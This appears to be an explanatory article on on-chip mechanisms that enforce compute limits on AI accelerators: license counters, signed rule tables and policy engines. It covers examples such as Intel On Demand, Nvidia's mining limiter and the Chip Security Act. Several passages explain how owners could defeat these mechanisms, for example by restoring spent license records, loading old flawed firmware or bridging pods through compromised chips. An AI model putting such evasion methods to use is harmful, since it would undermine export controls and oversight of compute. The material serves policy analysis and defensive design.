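# Fixed license counters and programmable policy engines on AI chips

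## The parts of an on-chip governance mechanism

An on-chip governance mechanism is a set of circuits or firmware (low-level software stored in a device) that makes an AI chip enforce a rule about its own use. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference, and include the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. The rule might cap the computation a chip performs before its owner needs new permission, or limit how many chips can work together. Researchers have proposed mechanisms ranging from a simple counter to a small processor that runs policy code signed by a regulator. Most of these designs have not been built, although many of their components are already used in phones and servers for other purposes.

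### Why put the rule on the chip

A government can restrict who buys an AI chip, but it has few ways to learn where the chip goes afterwards. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated export enforcement as the leading near-term use of on-chip governance. It argued that broad export controls hurt American firms and are hard to enforce, and that smuggling had already begun. Later evidence supports the smuggling claim. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs chip-security legislation, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers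 are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. If a chip needs regular permission to keep running, a government can make a smuggled one useless by withholding that permission.

Other chips are sold lawfully but with conditions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a US rule that permits some sales to China if the parties have practices to keep the chips from the Chinese military. It also reports that two CNAS researchers, Janet Egan and James Sanders, consider certifications of these practices hard to verify because buyers can redirect chips once they are in the country. A chip that enforced some of the conditions itself would reduce reliance on the buyer's assurances.

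Agreements between states raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers to report their own computation. Rival powers would hardly accept self-reporting in a treaty that limited training runs. Ansari also found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature.

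### Five parts

Any mechanism that enforces a rule on the chip needs five parts: measurements, stored state, a decision rule, an actuator and a channel for signed instructions.

The mechanism uses measurements of how many operations the chip has performed, how long it has run and how much data it has exchanged with other chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links, according to a RAND report that Ansari summarises. But Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement against a determined opponent.

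Stored state is the information the mechanism keeps between measurements. The most important item is usually the usage allowance, which is the amount of work the chip may still do before it needs a new license. If the owner can restore an old, higher allowance by switching the chip off and on, the limit does not work. To prevent this, the designer must either keep the allowance in memory that survives a power cut and resists rewriting, or have the chip start with no allowance each time it powers on.

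The decision rule takes the measurements and the state and produces a verdict, such as "continue", "slow down" or "stop". The actuator carries out the verdict, for example by lowering the clock speed, disabling circuits that every calculation needs, or cutting the links between chips. It should be placed where the owner can't route work around it, because otherwise the owner can evade the mechanism without defeating the other four parts.

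The channel carries instructions to the chip from the authorizer, the party or parties whose signatures the chip accepts. CNAS suggested the manufacturer or a regulator for this role. The channel doesn't have to be a live connection. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that combines caps on FLOP with offline licensing. A technician could in principle carry a signed file into a data centre on a memory stick.

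An invented example shows the parts together. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and its owner loads a usage license, a signed message that lets the chip do a stated amount of work, for 10²¹ operations. The measuring circuit counts operations and the mechanism subtracts them from the stored allowance. At full speed the allowance lasts a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days; at half load it lasts about twenty-three. When it reaches zero, the decision rule returns "stop" and the actuator disables the arithmetic units until another license arrives. (A usage license in this sense is different from an export license, the government permit to ship the chip abroad.)

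### The security terms

Trust in the channel depends on the signatures sent over it. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use the public key to forge a signature. The chip therefore stores only the public key, and extracting it does not let an attacker issue licenses.

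A valid signature does not stop an owner from loading the same license twice. To prevent this, designers have the chip put a fresh nonce (a number used once) in each request and accept only a license that contains it. Designers can also require k-of-n approval, under which an instruction is valid only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. With two-of-three approval, one stolen key or one hostile government is not enough to issue a license.

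Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by an accepted key. An old firmware version with a known flaw can still pass this check, because its signature is valid. Rollback protection blocks such versions by storing a minimum version number and rejecting any firmware below it.

Attestation is a chip's signed report on its own identity, firmware or state. The chip signs the report with an internal private key, and a remote inspector checks the signature. CNAS noted that Google already uses on-chip features to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

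The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the rule to hold. The attack surface is the inputs and interfaces through which an attacker can try to make the mechanism fail. The two can grow separately. For example, a second network port enlarges the attack surface, while ten thousand more lines of code behind the same port enlarge the trusted computing base.

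### Three designs, by what a signed message may change

A little notation makes the main comparison exact. Write the decision rule as

verdict = f(m, s, θ)

where m stands for the measurements, s for the stored state, θ for any adjustable values such as limits, and f for the procedure that combines them. The procedure also updates s as the chip works. The measurements come from the hardware, which leaves three things for a signed message to alter: an amount in s, the values in θ, or f itself.

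A license counter counts the chip's work c, subtracts it from an allowance A, and stops the work when A reaches zero. The authorizer's messages can change only the allowance, not this procedure. A license for L operations replaces A with A + L. Embedded off-switches, a hardware design that the researcher James Petrie proposed in 2025, work this way. They are thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks its own licenses, keeps its own allowance and stops its part of the chip's work when that allowance reaches zero.

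In a rule table, a message can replace a list of values that unchanging logic reads. The logic might compute a weighted charge,

A ← A − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

where each c counts one type of operation and each w is that type's weight. If regulators decided that low-precision arithmetic deserved a heavier charge, they could sign a new table with a higher weight for it. The table might also hold a maximum cluster size or the identifiers of permitted partner chips, provided that the designers built logic to read those entries.

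A policy engine is a processor on or beside the AI chip that runs signed policy code, and a message can replace the procedure it follows. The code runs either directly or through an interpreter, a program that carries out the code step by step and limits what it can access. In the proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, this part is called the "guarantee processor". New code can combine the available measurements in ways nobody foresaw, but it cannot use a quantity that the chip has no means of measuring.

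| Design | What a signed message may change | What stays fixed | An invented message |
|---|---|---|---|
| License counter | The amount of allowance | The rule and all its values | "Add 10²¹ operations" |
| Rule table | Limits, identifiers and weights | The logic that reads them | "Charge double for 8-bit arithmetic" |
| Policy engine | The decision code | The measurements and the actuator | "Run this new procedure, which charges only for jobs on more than 256 chips" |

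A table becomes a program if its entries can contain conditions and determine which entry the logic reads next. A workable test for telling data from a program is whether the logic goes through the same steps whatever the table contains. If it does, a reviewer can examine those steps once and then check only the values in each new table.

### Fixed rules and programmable processors

Whether a rule is fixed does not depend on whether engineers build it in circuits or in firmware. They can lay out a license counter as dedicated transistors or write it as a short program for a small processor already on the chip. In both cases, a license raises the owner's allowance but cannot change the rule.

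Whether a license counter is fixed depends on what other messages the chip accepts. Firmware normally has its own update channel and signing key. Unless the manufacturer has permanently closed that channel, whoever holds the key can replace a counter implemented in firmware, even if the people who issue licenses cannot. Anyone classifying a real product therefore has to list every kind of signed message it accepts, since the most powerful one determines how far the rule can change.

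Ansari instead divides metering proposals by where the mechanism sits: in thousands of small blocks across the chip, in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, or in the performance counters that chips already have. This division is useful for judging physical attacks, but it does not determine what a message may change, because an enclosed processor could run either a plain counter or elaborate policy code.

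### From the 2024 proposals to the Chip Security Act

Two reports from January 2024 set out early versions of these ideas. CNAS outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. This design combines a simple license with a much more powerful firmware channel, which CNAS saw as an advantage because governments could change the rules through a software update. RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms considered the cheaper option of adding logic to the counters in existing GPUs so that a license could set their maximum values.

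CNAS judged that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but that their makers had not generally designed them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need eighteen months to four years to close this gap. More than two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

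US legislators have pursued a narrower aim. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to verify workloads and to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. Those studies were the closest the bill came to usage control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on March 26, 2026, and The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, lists the vote as 42 to 0.

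By June the text had become looser. Huizenga's proposal for the House defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives Commerce a year to require some mechanism that shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. One option is a "ping" location check, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. Other options are on-site audits and periodic attestations, which here are statements by a trusted company rather than reports signed by a chip. The two studies of workloads and functionality no longer appear by name. The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside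 the United States. It contains no usage quota, rule table or policy code.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even this much, objecting to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

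As of December 4, 2026, the Act was close to passage but not yet law. Faisal reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had yet to release the final text. If the Act passes in something like its June form, Commerce will have the power to keep a record of exported chips' locations and users. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that Congress should require Commerce to keep this record because a later treaty could draw on it. On-chip licensing would need a similar record. CNAS held that its mechanisms would work only alongside a way to track who owns each chip and, where necessary, inspections for tampering.

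## License counters run in firmware

A license counter written in firmware needs no new silicon, so a manufacturer could add one to chips it has already sold, whereas a counter built into the circuit reaches customers only with a new generation of chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described the simplest firmware version that might work, more than a year before *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spread the counter over thousands of hardware blocks. Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could write a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, while a hardware counter would take two to four years. These are rough guesses, because manufacturers do not publish the internal details needed for firmer estimates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) agrees that firmware licensing could be introduced quickly,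 but warns that well-resourced actors may be able to tamper with it.

### The license and the control loop

Petrie's license is a small signed file containing one chip's identity, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time, which keeps the regulation simple. A chip probably also has several clocks, which firmware could compare to detect tampering. The drawback is that a cycle counts the same whether the chip is training a model, answering a customer's query or waiting for data. Petrie accepted this because the aim was to switch chips on or off, not to control what they did.

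The firmware runs a short loop:

1. After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for a license it can accept. The license must name this chip, carry a higher number than any license the chip has used, grant a sensible amount (not a negative one, for instance) and bear the regulator's valid signature.
2. If the chip finds no such license, it reports an error, requests one and does no computation.
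3. If it finds one, it records the license number as used, adds the allowed cycles to its meter and runs normally.
4. The meter falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The chip can hold several licenses at once, so a long job need not stop while the operator fetches the next one. But this also lets an owner hoard licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licenses, the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists an expiry date as a possible license field, and *Resourced Authority* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents, relies on licenses with both a budget and an expiry date. An expiry date would make hoarded licenses useless, but the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set back, whereas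 a cycle allowance requires only a counter.

The chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects that firmware from alteration. Petrie argued that manufacturers should probably not decide who gets licenses, since fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing one. But manufacturers would still hold the firmware signing key, and could replace the regulator by signing firmware with a different public key.

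### How long a license lasts

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For the PCIe card version of the H100, Nvidia (2022) gives a base clock of 1,125 MHz and a boost clock, the higher speed the chip can reach under load, of 1,755 MHz. At the boost clock the license lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.755 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days.

At the base clock, the license lasts 10.3 days. A regulator who stopped issuing such licenses could therefore expect a busy chip to halt in roughly a week, unless its owner had saved some.

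If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, as in the earlier invented example, one license covers about 5.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would use up about 17,500 licenses, or one week's supply for 17,500 chips.

### Remembering which licenses are spent

The record in step 3 is the hardest part of the loop to secure. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a license, and then restore the copy so the license looks unused. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

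Petrie prefers to store the record in eFuses, tiny on-chip elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Chips already use them to hold the minimum firmware version. Recording each new license uses up at least one fuse, so n spare fuses can record at most n licenses over the chip's life. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses, but nobody outside the manufacturer knows the number for the H100.

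The number of spare bits sets a minimum size for each license. The figures below assume that a chip runs continuously at 1,755 MHz for five years:

| Spare fuse bits | Time covered by each license | Cycles per license |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 277 | 6.6 days | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

With 100 bits, the regulator can issue a license only about every 18 days, so a chip that smugglers took just after a renewal would work for up to 18 days. With ten bits, it would work for up to half a year, which is too long for a regulator who wants to halt chips in an emergency.

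Power cuts make the shortage of fuses worse. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its license when it switches off, so each restart requires a new license and uses up at least one more fuse. A chip that restarted every ten days would use up 100 fuses within 1,000 days, well short of five years.

For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie offered an alternative that needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it sends a request with a fresh nonce to the regulator through the chip's owner. This makes the system more complicated, and every chip in a data centre needs a new exchange with the regulator after a power failure.

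### Why one flawed release stays dangerous

A firmware counter also depends on every release the manufacturer has ever signed. Petrie pointed out that a chip can run any signed release above its stored minimum version, so a single flawed release could remain usable indefinitely.

Suppose a chip has a minimum firmware version of 5. The manufacturer publishes version 6, which has a bug that lets the owner skip the meter, and fixes it a month later in version 7. A chip that installs version 7 and raises its minimum to 7 will reject version 6. But an owner who never installs version 7 can load version 6 at any time, even years later, because its signature is genuine, 6 is above the chip's stored minimum, and the chip cannot detect that the manufacturer has published a newer version.

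Security engineers know this problem from other devices. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who finds a device that has missed updates and offers it firmware that is newer than its current version but already obsolete. The attacker in such cases is normally a stranger, and the owner would have been willing to update, but under usage licensing the owner may be the attacker and can leave the chip out of date on purpose.

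Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes such a minimum in a shipping product, the Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers for robots and similar machines. Fuses hold the minimum, and the boot software burns more of them when it loads a newer release. Four groups of 32 fuses allow the minimum to rise 128 times. The modules do not have enough fuses for every piece of software, so most minimum versions are stored in a signed configuration file, and the fuses protect only the version of that file. The feature that raises this minimum is off until the customer burns a separate opt-in fuse. That default is reasonable for a customer who wants protection from outsiders, but a regulator could not leave the choice to the owner.

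The timing of the increase also matters. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections*, guidance from a US non-profit research organisation, compares two methods. A device can raise its minimum automatically once new firmware has started successfully. This gives an attacker no time to restore the old version, but it also removes the user's fallback if the new firmware proves faulty. Alternatively, the device can wait for a command from a management service, which keeps the fallback but leaves the device exposed until the command arrives. An owner who preferred the old, flawed version could block the command. Data-centre operators have good reasons to want a fallback, and Nvidia's practice varies. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning HGX Hopper systems from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, but its update guide for the newer DGX B200 system has a chapter on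 forcing a downgrade.

For new chips, Petrie proposes setting the minimum in the factory. For chips already sold, a government could compel the update or make future chip purchases depend on it. The owner could then prove compliance by providing an attestation that includes the new minimum. A regulator could also refuse licenses to chips with old firmware, but this threat works only on chips that still need licenses, and a chip running the flawed version 6 does not need them.

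### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold server processors with much of this machinery, for commercial reasons. Its On Demand programme let customers pay to activate circuits already in the processor, such as accelerators for encryption, compression and data movement. According to TechSpot, Intel unveiled the programme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, and customers could pay once or by usage. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

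Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how customers activated processor features on one of its servers. The customer bought a feature, received an authorization code by email, and entered the code on a website with the processor's unique identifier. The website generated an activation key for that processor, which the customer installed before switching the server off and on. A customer with several keys had to install them in the order received. If a processor failed, the customer could get a new key from the website to move the failed processor's features to its replacement.

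The processor used two files, a key certificate and a license. According to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation, the customer's software first wrote the certificate to the processor's protected memory, and the hardware then used it to check the license. Intel (2022) published the license format, which resembles Petrie's. It contains a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit license number, the processor's identifier and a list of features to enable.

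The processor could produce two reports, which Intel called certificates. The state certificate listed the installed licenses, along with a count of licenses that could only rise. The meter certificate held a running total of the time the processor had been powered and another for each metered feature, in units of one second by default. On request, the processor could sign hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the memory areas that held the data for both reports, so that a remote party could detect an altered copy. Because the license memory permitted only a limited number of updates, the processor restricted the number of license installations between restarts and warned when 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the permitted updates had been used.

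On Demand is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can tie signed licenses to individual processors, deliver them through ordinary data-centre tools and meter use afterwards. It is weaker evidence for a license counter, because the license format has no field for an amount of use, so the meter has no allowance to count down. *Add meter certificate support* (Box, 2022), an Intel engineer's change to the Linux kernel, describes the meter as a source of usage figures for Intel's "consumption model", meaning billing. An Intel processor without a license also kept working and lacked only the optional features, whereas Petrie's chip would do nothing.

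Customers had little reason to break On Demand's security, since doing so would have saved them only a fee on some accelerators. A government that wanted to train a frontier model on thousands of smuggled chips could justify a far more expensive attack, so On Demand's record is weak evidence of how such an attack would go.

Intel appears to have ended the programme. TechSpot reports that the company archived the public software repository on November 10, 2025, and removed many related web pages. HotHardware notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers mainly complained about paying again for circuits they had already bought. The programme failed commercially rather than on security, but its failure suggests that manufacturers would be reluctant to put licensing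 on AI chips unless a government required it or, as Petrie proposed, rewarded it by allowing sales that export rules would otherwise forbid.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is a closer parallel in one respect, because many customers wanted to defeat it. Miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half. (A driver is the program an operating system uses to control a device.) Petrie expected a license counter to be simpler to build, because the driver had to tell one workload from another, which is harder than counting.

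The card went on sale on February 25, 2021, and the limiter failed less than a month later because of Nvidia's own mistake. In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver lacked part of the limiter, and two German hardware sites confirmed that the card now mined at full speed. Nvidia told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", and withdrew it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that withdrawal could not undo the mistake because copies were already in circulation, the card accepted any copy signed by Nvidia, and the driver had no expiry date.

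The limiter remained partly effective. The faulty driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Some of Nvidia's other checks for signs of mining also still worked, including one for an unusually narrow connection between the card and the computer and another for a card with no monitor attached.

Nvidia released the repaired driver at the end of April. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. Smith's educated guess was that Nvidia had burned a fuse or two in the new cards to make them reject older low-level firmware, and that the newer firmware would require the newer driver. A check for driver 466.27 or higher would have accepted the faulty driver, 470.05, because Nvidia numbers its development branches separately. Rollback protection needs a separate version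 number that rises with every security fix.

This episode shows that the danger Petrie described requires no skilled attacker. Engineers need internal versions with the restrictions turned off to test a product, and one such version, signed and released by accident, was enough to defeat the limiter. Nvidia's repair reached only the cards it had not yet shipped. Setting a higher minimum in the factory would likewise protect only new AI chips, and owners of chips already sold would have to install the update themselves. The episode does not show how well a firmware counter would resist a state, because the limiter's opponents were miners who could earn about $5 a day from each unlocked card. Part of the limiter was also in a driver that users install on their own computers, which is easier to replace than firmware inside the chip.

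## Rule tables with signed parameters

To change the rule in a license counter, the manufacturer has to write, sign and distribute new firmware, which can go wrong, as Nvidia's faulty driver showed. But many rule changes keep the form of the rule and alter only its numbers. For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on competition with China, proposed a moving limit on the AI chips that American firms may sell there. The Commerce Department would set the limit from each chip generation's total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Similarly, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's training threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

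A rule table, with its fixed logic and signed values, suits changes of this kind. Nobody appears to have published a complete one for AI chips, with a defined format, evaluation order, defaults and permitted ranges. The three metering architectures that Ansari compares do not include one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on the bandwidth or latency of chip connections, and two include limits on operation rate or numerical precision. A table could hold such limits, but the comparison lists them as policies, not in a format that a chip could read.

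### Memory protection as a precedent

Ordinary processors already contain small rule tables. RISC-V, an open standard for processor designs, defines memory-protection registers with up to 64 entries. Each entry specifies a range of memory addresses and whether programs may read from it, write to it or execute code in it. When a program tries to use an address, the hardware checks it against the entries and applies the lowest-numbered match. If nothing matches, the request fails unless it comes from the processor's most privileged software.

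Privileged software can rewrite the table's entries but not the comparison logic. If each entry has its own comparator, the hardware can check all the entries at once, in the same short time whatever they contain. By contrast, the running time of a program with loops can depend on its data.

The owner of an AI chip usually controls its privileged software, so the chip would need to verify a rule table's signature before using it. The chip would do this once, when the table arrived, and copy the values into memory that the owner could not write to. Later lookups would need no cryptography. Tables would also need rollback protection, as firmware does.

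### RAND's Fixed Set

RAND's 2024 report introduced the Fixed Set, a rule that lets a chip use its fast links only with listed partners. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* gives the report's subtitle, which refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two US export-control categories. A manufacturer might be allowed to sell powerful chips abroad if buyers could not join thousands of them into a training cluster.

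*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the rule would work. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorize each one to connect only with the others in it. Data would move quickly inside the pod and very slowly across its boundary. The chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found one.

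*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very little external bandwidth, enough for inference but not for training. Such a limit is possible because training sends far more data than inference. As an invented example, suppose several such pods jointly train a model with 70 billion parameters. After a training step, each pod sends the others its gradients, the corrections that training computes for the parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, this is 1.12 × 10¹² bits, which takes 2.8 seconds to send over an external link of 400 gigabits per second and about 13 days at 1 megabit per second. For inference, the slower link can carry about 31,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second at 32 bits per token.

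If the factory sets the list of partners permanently, the Fixed Set is not a signed table, because no message can change it. A permanent list would cause trouble, since chips in large clusters fail fairly often and operators have to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update the list securely.

They also describe an "adjustable cap", which is closer to a rule table, in effect one with a single value. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and limits how many it will communicate with. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can authorize a new limit. The chips check the limit periodically and cut connections if it has fallen. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether such limits can be made adjustable without giving moderately resourced attackers a way around them.

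Either design has to control the links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic leaving a chip and giving decryption keys only to permitted partners. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt traffic over PCIe, its connection to the host computer, but it would probably need similar circuits for NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs.

An attacker could get around link limits, but not usage allowances, by compromising only a few chips and using them as bridges to pass averaged gradients between pods. Researchers are also developing training methods that need less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore recommends link limits only alongside mechanisms that track or cap total computation over time.

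### flexHEG's parameter file

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a parameter file for the guarantee processor, in which changes within a specified range could need fewer approvals than a full system update. The suggestion is only half a sentence long and doesn't specify the parameters or the ranges. Since the guarantee processor runs general code, the file would be a rule table inside a policy engine.

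The permitted ranges are the useful part of the idea. If only a whole-system update can change them, neither a typo nor a stolen parameter-signing key can move a limit outside its range.

An owner might also decline to load a stricter table. Petrie and Aarne address skipped updates in general by having the chip require periodic licenses, each of which specifies a minimum version number. A chip whose rules are older than that minimum stops working. If licenses last three months, an owner can delay a stricter rule by at most three months.

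### Settings that slow a chip

The proposals above mostly stop a chip or restrict its links. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) describes circuits that slow an AI chip by adjustable amounts. They are meant to restrain a dangerous AI model or a malicious user while a program is running. The paper does not propose a rule table, but each circuit takes a level number as input, which a table could supply.

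The team used Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle, and configured it to resemble Nvidia's A100. They ran calculations from the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and tested prefill, in which a model processes the prompt, separately from decode, in which it writes the answer token by token. They selected four of ten candidate settings in the memory system. The table shows how much the simulated chip slowed down with one-eighth of each resource, or eight times the normal delay. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

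| Setting | What it restricts | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | The part of the L2 cache (fast memory shared across the chip) that accepts new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | How quickly the L2 cache starts on a request | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | How often the L2 cache can send a response | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
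| Shared-memory ports | How many banks of a core's local memory it can use at once | 63% | 17% | None |

Ma and Forzani say each setting needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, although two of their own formulas give slightly higher numbers. Either figure is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. They kept the circuitry small by adapting familiar designs. The L2 size setting, for example, resembles Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which reserves part of a server processor's cache for high-priority programs.

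The circuits change level in one clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. It takes about 5,000 cycles after a change to the shared-memory ports. After a change to L2 size it takes about 80,000, because data already in the closed part of the cache remains usable until the program moves on to other data. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip. Six other GPU programs, from scientific computing to graphics, generally lost much less speed than the language models did.

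A table that used these settings would need to combine them, because L2 latency mainly slows calculations on small batches, while the other three mainly slow large ones. The changeover comes at a batch dimension of roughly 512 to 1,024. An operator who faced only a latency limit could avoid much of the slowdown by processing more requests together. The results come from simulated inference. The team did not test training or build the circuits in silicon, and the flip-flop counts leave out the hardware that would check a signed instruction.

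### A worked table

The following table is an invention for illustration. It has 64 entries of 16 bytes each, which makes 1,024 bytes, or 1 KB. Each entry has these fields:

- number format (1 byte), such as 8-bit or 16-bit
- chip group (4 bytes), the group of the partner chip
- counting weight (2 bytes), in hundredths
- link-speed cap (4 bytes), in Mb/s
- an on/off flag (1 byte) and 4 spare bytes

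The number format and chip group are conditions, and the weight and cap are results. The hardware reads the format from the instruction itself and the group from the partner's cryptographic identity, so the owner cannot misdescribe a job. As in the RISC-V registers, the lowest-numbered matching entry decides. Version 1 of the table uses four entries and switches off the other 60:

| Entry | Number format | Partner's group | Weight | Link-speed cap |
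|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8-bit | 7 | 0.5 | 400,000 Mb/s |
| 1 | Any | 7 | 1.0 | 400,000 Mb/s |
| 2 | 8-bit | Any | 0.5 | 100 Mb/s |
| 3 | Any | Any | 1.0 | 100 Mb/s |

Group 7 is the chip's own pod. The table sets full speed inside the pod and a low speed elsewhere, and counts an 8-bit operation at half the rate of other operations.

Suppose a job performs 10¹⁸ operations in 8-bit format and sends 2 gigabytes of results to a chip in group 12. The chip evaluates the request as follows:

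1. It compares "8-bit, group 12" with all 64 entries.
2. Entries 0 and 1 do not match, because they require group 7. Entries 2 and 3 both match.
3. Entry 2 has the lower number, so the chip uses its weight of 0.5 and its cap of 100 Mb/s.
4. The chip subtracts 0.5 × 10¹⁸ operations from its allowance and sends the data, which takes 160 seconds.

The authorizer now decides that 100 Mb/s is too generous and signs version 2, which lowers the cap in entry 2 to 1 Mb/s. The chip checks the signature, the version number and the permitted ranges. It then stores the new table in spare memory and switches over between requests, so that no lookup mixes old and new values. The update doesn't change the circuits or firmware. The same job uses the same allowance as before, but the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours.

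### Order, defaults and bad values

Version 2 contains a mistake. The authorizer lowered the cap in entry 2 but left entry 3 at 100 Mb/s. If the owner switches the job to 16-bit arithmetic, the request matches entry 3 and the data travels at the old speed. The charge per operation doubles, but the owner may accept that for a link a hundred times faster.

The order of entries can also keep a rule from taking effect. Suppose the authorizer learns that smugglers hold the chips in group 12 and adds an entry 4 that sets the cap for that group to zero. The new entry has no effect, because every request involving group 12 already matches entry 2 or entry 3. The signature is valid and the chip reports no error. Mistakenly moving entry 3 to the top would be easier to notice, because that entry would then match every request and links inside the pod would drop from 400,000 Mb/s to 100 Mb/s.

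Designers could make the order of entries irrelevant by having the logic apply the strictest values among all matching entries. The new entry for group 12 would then work in any position. But the authorizer could no longer write a general rule with exceptions. Entry 3 also matches requests from the chip's own pod, so it would limit them to 100 Mb/s. The authorizer would have to replace it with separate entries for every other group.

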